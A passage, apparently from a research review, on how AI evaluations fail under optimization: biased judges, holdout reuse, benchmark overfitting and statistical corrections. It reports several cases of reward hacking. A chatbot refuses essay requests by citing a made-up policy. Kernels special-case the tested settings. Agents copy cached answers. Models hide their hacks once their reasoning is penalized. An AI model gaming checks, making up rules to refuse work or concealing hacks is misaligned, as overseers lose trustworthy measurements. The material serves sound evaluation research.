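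On a mathematics task with exact answers, a version of the guarantee that doesn't assume normal tails was valid but too loose to be useful. With 80 pairs of answers, its allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was 0.017. A useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs, by the paper's estimate. Averaging five reward models still helped in practice. The panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did and overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.11 less. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

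### Judges that training never used

The correlations above come from ordinary outputs, and training can raise them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem, and measured accuracy with an exact check that was not used in training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges that had not been used in training.

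| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

AI safety researchers call this kind of damage to an unused check "feedback spillover". The Llama judge looks the least affected, but it also accepted fewer right answers, 75% before training and 65% after. It could then barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and a stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Its overall pass rate rose from about 54% to 58%, so developers who relied on it as a held-out check would have seen a modest improvement where there was none. With the 14B judge, they would have seen a rise from about 65% to 80%.

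Adding judges to the reward did not help either. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that the held-out 14B judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the solution scores how plausible an answer looks, and that judges from different developers score plausibility similarly.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was much smaller for models that made fewer errors. It cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% right and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

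Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the gold judge itself failed. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score a large set of answers, fine-tuned smaller judges to predict those scores, and trained chatbots against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the gold judge's score eventually fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's score kept rising, with a sharp jump after 700 to 1,000 steps.

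Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the best-scoring chatbot, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped answering requests. When a user asked for a short essay on good habits, it refused and cited a made-up platform policy against writing text. It then added a marker to suggest that the response was over, followed by a note praising the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it from working.

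The trick also worked on an evaluator from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the chatbot beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark's judge, prompts and scoring format all differed from the experiment's, so the chatbot would have passed a check that used a new judge and new cases.

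One comparison suggests that the gold judge's weakness got into the training signal through its written reasoning. Most of the reasoning judges had learned from that reasoning as well as from the gold judge's scores. Liu and colleagues also trained judges on the scores alone. In the 4-billion-parameter versions, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary answers (85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). But chatbots trained against the scores-only judges did not earn high marks from the gold judge. Judges that learned from the reasoning probably picked up some of the gold judge's blind spots, although the experiment does not test this directly. If so, a judge is a poor independent check on a system trained against another judge that learned from it.

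A second judge sometimes confirms that a gain is real. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search improved a research agent's prompts using scores from one developer's judges. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different developer, then found a gain of 0.129 on 12 held-out tasks, against 0.069 from the original judges. One of the researchers also marked 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The relevance judge disagreed with the researcher in 10 cases, and was too strict each time. These checks are limited evidence that the gain is real. Prompt search also optimizes less strongly against a judge than reinforcement learning does, which may be why the gain held up.

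### Judging without being led by the answer

Zhou found a model judge that accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's. The same model, shown the same candidate answers, accepted 72% of the wrong ones when the prompt instead told it to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers.

If the judge accepts an answer only when it matches its own, a wrong answer passes only when the judge independently makes the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes, which was about 7% of the time for this judge. Optimizing the candidate's wording cannot change this limit, because the wording doesn't affect the judge's own solution. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge never saw the candidate's working. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

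The method needs a final answer that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the task. It made a weak judge slightly worse on programming problems. It also doesn't help with essays or advice, where two good answers may have little in common.

### Labels on the final answers

When no judge can be trusted, developers can pay people to label the current candidate's answers, since existing labels describe a different candidate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two standard ways to correct a judge with labels. One estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and the other estimates the judge's average bias.

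Zhou's figures show that both corrections can greatly overestimate accuracy when they use old labels. Before training, the judge passed 72% of answers and accuracy was 21%, so the judge's bias was 51 points. Subtracting 51 points from the later pass rate of 94% gives an estimated accuracy of 43%. Assuming instead that the judge still accepts 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones gives about 90%. True accuracy was then 20%, so either correction would have made a model that had not improved look much better.

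The drift also occurs with judges much larger than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of right answers. The most accurate judge, with 7 billion parameters, initially accepted 16% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, but accepted 47% by steps 101 to 150. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. Training the larger of Wang's two models on exact answers with the same recipe raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the recipe could improve that model when the reward was right.

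Developers could reweight the old labels, but Lamparth and colleagues' warning about reweighted audit sets applies here. If the new chatbot often gives answers that the old one rarely gave, a few labels carry nearly all the weight. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied the same problem in choosing which customers should get an offer. In one of Li's settings, the effective sample was 96% of the records when the old rule favoured the same actions as the new one and 6% when it did not. At 6%, 400 old labels would be equivalent to 24. An optimized chatbot is probably closer to the 6% case, because its most suspicious answers are ones that the old chatbot almost never gave.

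Gupta and Joshi accordingly recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the trained model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

### Combining a few labels with many judge scores

Human labels are expensive and judge scores are cheap, and prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge scores a large set of the final chatbot's answers, people label a small random sample of them, and the estimate of G is

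(average judge mark on the large set) + (average of human mark minus judge mark on the labelled sample).

The second term estimates the judge's bias for this chatbot, so the sum is correct on average no matter how biased the judge is. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose the judge passes 83% of 20,000 answers from the support chatbot. In a set of 400 answers labelled by people, 15% are answers the judge passes and people fail, and 2% are answers the judge fails and people pass. The estimated bias is therefore 13 points, which makes the estimate of G 70%. Its 95% interval is about ±3.9 points, compared with ±4.5 from the 400 labels alone. The judge's 20,000 marks narrow the interval about as much as 140 extra human labels would.

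A less accurate judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) examines chatbot comparisons in which GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as people 68% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the time, the formula above gives an estimate with 27% higher variance than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. With the best weight here, about 0.37, 400 human labels give about the same precision as 460 would without the judge. The paper also describes a model trained to predict from the text which comparisons the judge will get right.

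Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that corrections of this kind cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

The usual theory also assumes that developers fix the sampling scheme in advance. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), newer versions allow developers to choose which answers to label, or which pair of models to compare next, based on earlier labels. Choosing what to label or compare is a different problem from a search that rewrites the chatbot after each estimate.

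### The price of reusing gold labels

A human grader's mark can serve as the metric in a holdout theorem, under the same conditions as any other metric. The population value that the theorem bounds is then G, if we accept the graders' verdicts as G. With 400 labels between 0 and 1, used once at the end of the search, Hoeffding's inequality gives

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2·400) ) ≈ 0.068,

or ±6.8 points with 95% confidence. This is wider than the ±4.5 above because it holds for any distribution of marks and any sample size.

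The interval widens if the developers use the same 400 labels to guide the search. Suppose they try 50 versions and learn only whether each one beats the best so far, with at most 7 improvements. The transcript-counting bound of Bertran and colleagues then gives ±16.6 points at the seventh improvement. Restoring ±6.8 would take about 2,400 labels. If the developers saw the exact score of every version, the bound would be about ±61 points, too wide to be useful.

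Reusing questions doesn't reduce grading when the candidates write free text, because each new version of the chatbot gives new answers. The graders must mark 400 answers for each of the 50 versions whether the questions are old or fresh. If the developers draw 400 fresh questions each time, the union bound puts all 50 scores within ±9.7 points, even if the developers see exact scores. Reuse does make it easier to compare two versions, since hard questions are hard for both. It saves the most work when a program can check any candidate's answers against stored labels, such as the correct answers to mathematics problems.

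Gold labels also stop being a valid holdout once developers use them to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes engineers who adjusted a judge's instructions until its verdicts exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. It reports that the same instructions matched 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. Some of the drop may come from differences between the small set and the rest. But the engineers had optimized the 80% score, so they needed a separate holdout to check it.

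Putting gold labels into the training reward also means they can no longer serve as an independent test, and it may not work unless the labels are frequent. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training alternated between a flawed checker and an exact one. With an exact check every ten steps, models that would otherwise have stalled kept improving, though more slowly than with a clean checker. Preventing collapse took an exact check every two steps, and the model still kept producing the trigger that the flawed checker rewarded.

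### When the graders are wrong

Human graders are evaluators as well, and they can be fooled. Zhou cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people sometimes prefer convincing answers to correct ones, and work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who grade them. If H is the average mark that the graders would give over all cases, then

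M − G = (M − H) + (H − G).

Gold labels measure the first bracket. The second stays hidden however many labels the developers buy from the same graders.

Graders don't need to be perfect to be a useful check. If they pass 6% too many answers from every version, the choice between versions is unaffected. A search that never receives their marks can raise H − G only through errors that the graders share with the judge. Some human errors seem to be less alike than those of models. Kohli's effective number of votes was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on the three sets of questions about sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, although the test defined the correct answer as the human majority. Few people who asked for an essay would be satisfied with a made-up policy against writing one, but both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 accepted that answer.

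Fresh human labels are least useful for catching errors that people and models share, such as trusting a confident tone. They work better when graders use evidence that the judge did not have. A grader who looks up the refund policy will catch a polite but incorrect reply that a grader who only reads the reply may miss. Asking graders to write down their own answer first would probably help too, though Zhou tested that only on models.

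The reply also assumes that the search never uses the graders' marks. If developers send every new version to the same graders and keep the versions those graders prefer, the search optimizes H, and H − G can grow as M − G did. Fresh questions would keep the estimate of H accurate but would not show this growth. Developers would need different evidence to detect it, such as whether customers who were promised refunds received them.

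## Evidence from competitions, benchmarks and working systems

In machine-learning competitions and public benchmarks, people who mostly wanted to build good models have reused holdout sets for years. Researchers have used the results to check how often the overfitting that theory allows actually happens. Reports on automated systems in use are less systematic and usually come from one developer or one small audit, but they describe failures that well-run competitions rarely produce.

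### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public scores while the competition runs, and the private scores decide the winners. The public part is therefore a holdout that everyone reuses, and the private part supplies fresh cases from the same population.

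Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, most of which had thousands of test cases. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Even in the tenth of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst, public accuracy typically exceeded private accuracy by less than 1 point.

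Overfitting in one speech-recognition competition was far below the worst case. Competitors made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 recordings, but the top submissions' public and private scores differed by only about a point, and the private scores tended to be higher. If one competitor had used that many random guessers in a majority attack on a yes-or-no task of the same size, the public score would have been about 99% and the private score 50%.

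The five exceptions mostly broke the conditions of the holdout theorems. In one, the split between public and private cases was not random. In another, about 4,000 cases came from brain recordings of only seven people, so the cases were far from independent. The other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues count none of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases.

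A stricter test found signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. Some of this may be an artifact, because many competitors use the same software, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. With 200,000 test cases, a difference too small to matter can also be statistically significant. There was probably some real overfitting, but not enough to change which submissions looked good.

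The comparison cannot detect evaluator bias, since Kaggle applies the same metric to both parts.

### Rebuilt image benchmarks

Benchmarks stay in use for much longer than competitions. Holdout reuse is unusually open with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Fregonara and colleagues point out that its official test labels are secret, so researchers commonly choose models and report results on the same "validation" images.

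In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, then rescored models from a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the drop equaled about five years of progress.

Such a drop could come from overfitting to the old test images, a difference between the old and new image populations, or bad luck in the draw of new images. Luck accounts for only about 1 point either way, because the new ImageNet set has 10,000 images. The other two causes are harder to separate. Recht and colleagues reasoned that overfitting should make newer models lose more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test set, but the more accurate models lost less.

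| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features, an older method | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best network | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, an early deep network | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' rankings hardly changed. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

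This is good evidence against overfitting that grew over the years. It is weaker evidence against an equal amount of overfitting in every model, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Growing overfitting could also stay hidden if newer models did much better on harder images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people per image whether it matched its label, then selected new images whose approval rates matched those of the old ones. Ten votes give a noisy estimate, and the pool of candidates contained many unclear images. An image with a high approval rate was therefore often a less clear one that its raters happened to approve.

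This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, arising in the construction of the test set. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplest model, a set matched on n votes per image behaves like a mixture of the intended images and unselected ones. The share of unselected images is c/(n + c), where c is larger when the images in the pool are more alike. With c = 4 and ten votes, the unselected share is 29%.

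In the original votes, the new images looked slightly clearer than the old ones, with approval rates of 73% and 71%. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per image and found rates of 81% for the new images and 85% for the old ones. After they corrected for the difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting can account for at most this remainder, which also includes the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

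### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that benchmarks remain useful despite repeated use because the models tested on them are similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. When two models fail on the same images, a lucky draw of test images raises both scores, so luck has less influence on which model scores higher.

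As a rough calculation, suppose researchers test 1,000 models on 50,000 images, each model has a true accuracy of 75.6%, and the models are chosen without looking at the test scores. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. If every pair of models agreed on 85% of images, it would be about 0.4 points too high. Similarity between models therefore reduces the overstatement by about a third, but it was already small because the test set is large.

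Mania and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a bound. For models that do not depend on the test images, a union bound lets researchers test about 257,000 models on ImageNet and keep every score within 1 point of the truth, with 95% probability. Accounting for similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. They also prove that similarity can square the number of rounds of adaptive search a holdout supports. The proof assumes similarity among all the models the researchers might have built after any possible feedback. The measurements cover only 66 published models, so they do not establish that this condition holds.

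Another explanation, from work by Feldman and colleagues that Mania and colleagues cite, is that a task with many classes is harder to overfit. The majority attack depends on how much random guessers' scores vary. On n cases, the standard deviation of their accuracy is about 0.03/√n with 1,000 classes, against 0.5/√n with two. On 50,000 ImageNet images, a random guesser would get about 50 right, give or take 7, so its score gives an attacker very little information. This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for Kaggle competitions with only two.

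Researchers' habits may also help. Blum and Hardt argued that the holdout leaks less information when analysts respond only to improvements, as in the Ladder mechanism. Mania and colleagues think several such explanations are true at once.

Later work mostly supports the reassuring picture. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that reached similar conclusions across more benchmarks. The one important exception they cite is a finding that Bayesian optimization, an automated search that uses earlier scores to choose the next settings to try, can substantially overfit a validation set.

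### Test settings that a program can recognize

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined automated searches whose test cases were not drawn at random. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote the current best kernel and was told the new version's speed and correctness on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes. The search kept the new version if its combined score was higher. Afterwards, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out setting.

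In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the tested settings. Sixteen of these speedups disappeared on the held-out setting, and Gallego traced the cause of each.

| Cause of failure | Wins | Example | Speed-up, tested settings | Speed-up, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the tested settings and slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus on a proof-checking step | 8.14× | 0.90× |
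| Wrong results on settings that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini on a table-lookup proof | 36.5× | Incorrect |
| A method that suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 | Gemini on a sorting-like task | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room to run faster on the held-out setting | 2 | Gemini on a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the proof-checking example, every tested setting had the parameter d equal to 2. Opus wrote a fast path for that value and a slow general path for all others. The held-out setting had d equal to 3, so it ran on the slow path. The task description required general code and prohibited hard-coding such values. Opus complied by having the kernel read d at run time and then choose a path. No one had asked the models to exploit the test.

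Some failures were much harder to see in the code. In one, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine and more than doubled the speed in the tested mode, where each thread used the routine three times. The held-out mode used it fifteen times, which used up the processor's fastest storage and cut the speed to a third of the original. In another, a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion caused a wrong answer.

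These failures occurred because the tested settings did not represent the ones the kernels were supposed to handle, not because of bad luck in a random draw. They were not evaluator bias either, since speed and correctness were the right things to measure. A kernel that branches on a known setting resembles the chatbot that recognizes test questions. Random draws from a wide range of settings would have made most of these branches useless, because the search could not have tailored a kernel to each setting separately.

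The held-out setting was also useful only while the models could not anticipate it. Three of the twelve cryptography task descriptions accidentally disclosed it. Four winning kernels contained a branch written for the disclosed setting, and all four passed, with held-out speed-ups of 4 to 16 times. For these kernels, the held-out test showed only that a model had read the description. Gallego counts them as successes in the 30% failure rate. If we count them as failures and leave out the two kernels that had no room to improve, the failure rate is 18 of 53, or 34%.

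Gallego then repeated the three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four kinds of special branch disappeared when the description no longer named the held-out setting. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 times to 0.68 times, so the disclosure had hidden a kernel that was slower than the original. However, the overall share of kernels that passed did not change. Secrecy also did not always work, since one model prepared for a standard cryptographic output length that it could have guessed from public knowledge. Gallego therefore recommends held-out settings that nobody can list in advance, such as an unusual problem size or a different distribution of input data.

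The study used one type of chip and ran one search for each pair of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the proof-checking failure recurred with almost the same slowdown but through a different branch, and one of the wins did not recur. The 30% rate is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism seems robust.

Developers of whole AI models face the same incentive. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that misses some of what society needs, a developer who maximizes the published score can neglect the missing part, even if no test questions leak. Drawing the tasks at random and keeping them private until the developer has chosen a model restores the incentive to improve broadly, provided the developer expects tasks similar to those that matter. Each round of testing reveals more about the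 evaluator's tasks, so this protection wears off unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds of tasks.

### Cached answers and faulty scoring

An automated search can also find flaws in the system that runs the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the instructions for contract-review agents. In early runs, an agent passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. In a clean workspace without tools, an agent with the same instructions passed 32 (68.1%).

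The agents could read files, and their workspace contained results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. They looked up the current case and copied the answer. The same thing happened in six suites, all of which reported 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The difference may slightly overstate the effect of the cheating, because agents without tools sometimes got stuck trying to use them until the developers changed the instructions.

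The failure came from access to the answers, which violates the assumptions of the holdout theorems, and not from a lenient judge. The judge had to decide whether each answer matched the expected one, and a copied answer does. Fresh cases would have exposed the failure only if nobody had saved the answers to them in the same workspace.

The developers discovered the cheating by accident. One case's expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the contract, so no honest reviewer could pass it, yet the cheating agents did. The developers now include such impossible cases deliberately and investigate any perfect score. This check takes little effort and detects most leaks of expected answers, but it would not detect a search that only learns which vocabulary the judge favors.

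Two other failures in the same system would have gone undetected no matter how many fresh cases were tested. In one, an LLM rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and a search rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for every item. Because most reference scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search adopted the broken instructions. The program would have filled in 3s for new code too, so a holdout would probably have shown an improvement.

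In the other failure, the reference labels were wrong. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a particular phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One contract lacked required tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported this, but the report was scored as an error. The search then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This is the error H − G, the difference between the supposed gold labels and real quality. More labels from the same program would have repeated it.

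### Penalizing what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. If training penalizes the reasoning itself, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which this happened. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

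- The frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

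This is a causal failure of a proxy. Talk of hacking was useful evidence of hacking before the penalty, but the penalty reduced the talk without reducing the hacking. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the talk stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, but it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which may have come from further training.

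New tasks would not reveal the problem, because the model would be just as silent on them. Checking the solutions did reveal it.

Similar accidents elsewhere have had less clear effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that LLM graders had access to the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its models' reasoning had remained useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A grader's scores may not depend much on the reasoning it can read, which could explain why the damage varies.

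### Small test sets and automated search

The worst cases in the theory are rare when people reuse large benchmarks and much easier to find in automated systems. Test-set size explains much of the difference. In Gallego's searches, a kernel's score typically came from about three settings. Gallego calculates that even if the settings had been random draws, and the model had learned only whether each of ten kernels beat the previous best, the guaranteed margin of error would have been 1.33 times the range of possible scores. Guaranteeing a margin of a tenth of the range would have required about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed speeds that the models actually received.

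The contract-review system had a similar problem. Most of its held-out sets contained four to eight cases, so one case changed the score by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout at all. The largest suite had 81 search cases and 19 held-out cases, and one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* treats the close match as real evidence that the improvement carried over, but the held-out gain was only two cases, and one case more or less would have made it about 16 or 5 points.

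Field reports cannot show how much of the trouble comes from automation, because the automated systems also had small test sets and gave their agents detailed feedback or access to files. The experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that automation alone is not enough to cause it, since their agents overfitted very little on holdouts of thousands of cases that they could not read. But automation makes it easy to run hundreds of searches on a quickly assembled test set, and few teams collect 10,000 cases for every prompt they want to improve.
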